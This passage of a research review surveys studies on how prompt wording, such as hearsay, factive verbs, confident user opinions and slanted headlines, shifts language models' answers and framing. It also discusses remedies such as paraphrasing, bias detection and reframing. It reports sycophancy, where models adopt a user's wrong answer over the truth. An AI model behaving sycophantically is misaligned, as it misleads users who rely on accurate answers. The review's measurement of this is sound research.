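GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, but researchers have kept testing whether models react to similar wording. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), who cite Patel and Pavlick among earlier work on bias, added 50 phrases to quiz questions in *Navigating the Grey Area*. A typical prompt was a question about the capital of France followed by "I think it's", which the model then had to complete.

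GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of phrase. It answered only 14% of questions about capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but got perfect scores after many other phrases. Factive verbs such as "realize" lowered accuracy the most, even though they presuppose that what follows is true. On general trivia, GPT-3 averaged 35% after phrases with factive verbs and 47% after other phrases. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which averaged 77% and 82%.

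Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in The Pile, a large collection of training text. In its question-and-answer forums, phrases like "I'm sure" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Phrases like "maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. A model that has learned this pattern may be less likely to produce a correct answer after "I'm sure", because the phrase is more common in questions. This fits Patel and Pavlick's idea that models associate words with the contexts where they usually appear. But the count covered expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" and "It must be". It did not include factive verbs, which had the largest effect, so the cause of that effect is still a guess.

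### "You learned" or "someone said"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran a test on current models that is closer to the 2021 question. Each item describes a situation and asks how likely a statement about it is, from 0% to 100%. The model then gets the same question with an extra sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The same extra sentence follows either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

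For each item, Jhang calculated how far the estimates moved in the expected direction:

movement = (p1 − p2) / 2

Here p1 is the estimate after a sentence that supports the statement, and p2 is the estimate after one that counts against it. With "you learned", supporting sentences raised GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates by an average of 25.9 points and opposing ones lowered them by 24.7, so the movement, which is the average of the two changes, was 25.3 points. With "someone said", the changes were 23.3 and 16.5 points, and the movement was 19.9, which is 5.4 points smaller.

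Jhang tested 13 models in 15 configurations, testing two of them twice with different settings or means of access. The report reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or 11% to 37% of the movement after "you learned". The table gives the average changes for seven configurations.

| Model | Supporting sentence: learned | Supporting sentence: said | Opposing sentence: learned | Opposing sentence: said | Reduction in movement |
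|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +26.9 | +25.5 | −26.4 | −19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 | 4.1 |

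The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, with a reduction of 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5 4B, whose estimates moved 0.6 points more after a report. Neither result rules out a small effect in the usual direction. Jhang had decided beforehand that differences below 5 points were of little interest. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 8.9 points, was clearly above that threshold after allowing for chance.

Some estimates moved the wrong way, for example by rising after a sentence that should have lowered them. Jhang found that these reversals were more common after "someone said" in all seven configurations in the table. The rate rose from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that a report can change the direction of the movement as well as its size. One possible reason is that people often use "someone said", like "claimed", when they don't quite believe the thing themselves.

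Random variation could also produce more reversals when a model discounts the report. The estimates before and after the extra sentence come from separate calls to the model, and two answers to an identical prompt differed by 2 points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 8 to 10 points for the two smallest models in the table. If an estimate would otherwise rise by 6 points, a random error of 5 points downward still leaves a small rise. If the model discounts the report and the estimate would otherwise rise by only 4 points, the same error turns the rise into a fall.

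Noise can hardly explain the most extreme cases, though. In an item about two college football players, the extra sentence stated that the players were all 10 years old. One version of Gemma 4 lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt introduced this with "learned", but raised it to 100% when the prompt used "someone said", apparently because it treated the remark as absurd.

We can't tell whether these models discount reports too much or too little, because Jhang had no human estimates for comparison. The items come from a collection in which people had marked only the direction of each sentence's effect. Most people would presumably trust an anonymous remark less than an established fact, so we would want a careful reader to discount such remarks somewhat.

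The comparison between "you learned" and "someone said" also differs from one between "said" and "claimed", because only "you learned" implies that what follows is true. Replacing "said" with "claimed" could well have a smaller effect than the one Jhang measured.

### False beliefs and wrong opinions

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested which ways of stating a falsehood are most likely to mislead a model. They replaced the correct answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one and stated each false claim in 19 ways. After a prompt such as "The capital of France is London", they asked whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. They counted a model as following the prompt only if it answered no about Paris and yes about London. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and dropped two that had learned too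 few of the facts.

Reports of somebody's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive, along with rhetorical questions and statements with "might". Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive. Hearsay ("I've heard that") did not differ significantly from the average, so attributing a statement to somebody else does not always weaken it. Sentences beginning with "Suppose" also ranked high, but a model that answers "London" after one may only be following the instruction.

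In most of the pairs Du and colleagues compared, a model trained to follow instructions was less likely to accept the falsehood than the same model without that training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no such training, so prompts may influence today's assistants less than they influenced the models of 2021, at least when the prompt contradicts something the assistant learned in training.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, posing each one alone, with a correct opinion, and with a wrong opinion, and they worded the opinions in 21 ways. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy by 0.29, from 0.57 to 0.28. The next most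 harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert and cut accuracy by 0.16. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" had the least influence, whether X was right or wrong.

The figure of 0.29 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of the word "we". The question is what "we" think, and it follows a statement that we think X, so X is a reasonable reply even from a model that would otherwise answer correctly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. Claims of expertise or authority over the model mattered much less, since the choice of wording within each of these groups changed accuracy by at most 0.02.

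All of these experiments record whether an answer is correct, whether a model accepts a falsehood, or how much probability it assigns to a statement, and the answer is usually a single word or number. Patel and Pavlick instead measured the style and subject of long continuations. A model could give a right or wrong answer in any tone, so the newer results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that biased prompts lead to more emotional text.

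### What should a neutral model do?

Patel and Pavlick saw sensitivity to wording both as a sign of linguistic skill and as a risk in products that deal directly with the public. Whether a reaction to "claimed" is a fault depends on what we mean by neutrality, and the word covers at least three different demands:

- A model should ignore the slant in a prompt and respond as if the wording had been neutral.
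- A model should understand the slant but not amplify it.
- A model should use neutral words in its own text, however the user writes.

Ignoring the slant makes most sense for questions with a settled answer. The capital of France is the same however confident the user sounds, so the changes in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Seo and colleagues found after misleading wording are errors. But all 14 models in the sycophancy study were most accurate when the user suggested the correct answer, and a model that disregarded every opinion would lose that help.

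In Jhang's experiment, ignoring the wording would be a mistake, because hearsay is weaker evidence than an established fact. If a neutral model is one that ignores wording, gpt-oss-120b is the most neutral in the table, since it treated the two almost alike, but it may also be the worst at taking the strength of evidence into account.

To understand a slanted sentence such as "Bush claimed that the Patriot Act had helped", a model must distinguish what Bush said, what the writer thinks of it and what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models often confuse a speaker's belief with the facts. They gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but with "believe" the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it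 was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false statements.

The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, their average accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% across four verbs and phrases such as "believe" and "am certain". So the models could track what the speaker had said about their own belief, but didn't do so reliably without that instruction. A model could make the same mistake with a reported claim, for example by evaluating the Patriot Act when asked about the writer's attitude to Bush's statement.

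An experiment on Chinese news headlines comes closer to separating understanding slant from amplifying it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five versions of a headline for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales. A model that understands slant should rate a slanted headline as more misleading but not rate the event as more severe, because the event is the same.

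The models rated slanted headlines as more misleading, but the slant still changed their ratings of the event's severity. A negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points compared with an objective headline. Among twenty human raters, who saw only the real events, the increase was similar, at 0.76. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals for these differences, but the direction was the same in all four models.

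### Neutral words in the model's own text

A model can also introduce a slant that the user never expressed. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems had written of BBC articles. They called a summary "framed" if it favoured one interpretation of the event, for instance through evaluative wording, selective emphasis or assigning blame. In one example, the human summariser wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

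Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the totals:

framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the models' votes labelled 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be 53%. Human-written summaries of political news also had roughly that rate, and nearly all of the more capable systems exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger systems exceeded that too. Systems with extra training on these BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval) than the same systems without it, so training on restrained examples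 may reduce framing.

The correction assumes that the voting models make the same kinds of mistakes with every system, which may not be true when GPT models judge other GPT models. The summaries are also old, and the most capable systems that wrote them are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The study compares the summaries with human summaries rather than with the articles, so a framed summary may only repeat the slant of its article. The study therefore shows that these systems often failed to write neutrally, but not how much of the slant they added themselves.

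### Would the proposed remedies work?

Patel and Pavlick suggested two remedies for biased wording in prompts but tested neither. If a user chooses a slanted word by accident, software could paraphrase the prompt before the model responds. A program that detects biased wording could also block deliberate attempts to get misleading or opinionated text with slanted prompts.

Paraphrasing can remove meaning along with the slant. A user who writes "claimed" may have good reason to doubt the statement, and changing the word to "said" removes that doubt from the prompt. In a case like the engineer's plea bargain, a paraphrase could also leave out a fact. Software would have to determine whether the user chose the word deliberately, and the prompt alone often doesn't show this.

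Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, avoided this problem by keeping the original prompt and adding an alternative. The model sees the question reworded from the opposite angle, so "men are more rational than women" might become "women are more emotional than men". It then writes guidelines for a fair answer and revises its first response. They tested this with eight models on questions about social stereotypes. The models had shown about twice as much bias on negative questions as on positive ones, and the method reduced this gap by 92% on average.

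This is encouraging, but the problem is easier in this test than in ordinary writing. The questions deliberately leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model that always gave this answer would have no bias and no gap. When a user asks for a paragraph about the Patriot Act, there is no equally safe reply.

Detection was unreliable when Patel and Pavlick proposed it. The best-known detector, which Recasens and colleagues built in 2013, picked out the word an editor had changed in 34% of sentences. Online workers did about as well, but a detector with that accuracy would miss most slanted prompts. The three GPT models that voted on news summaries did better at the easier task of deciding whether a whole text was framed, without finding the word responsible, but the experts disagreed with more than a fifth of their "framed"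 labels. A filter with that error rate would block many innocent users, including people who wrote "claimed" about a claim that is doubtful.

Giving models more context may reduce the effect of wording where rewording and filtering do not. When Zhou and Zhang gave the models the full article along with the headline, the effect of the wording on severity ratings fell by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. Patel and Pavlick's prompts were single sentences taken out of their articles, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little information besides the wording.
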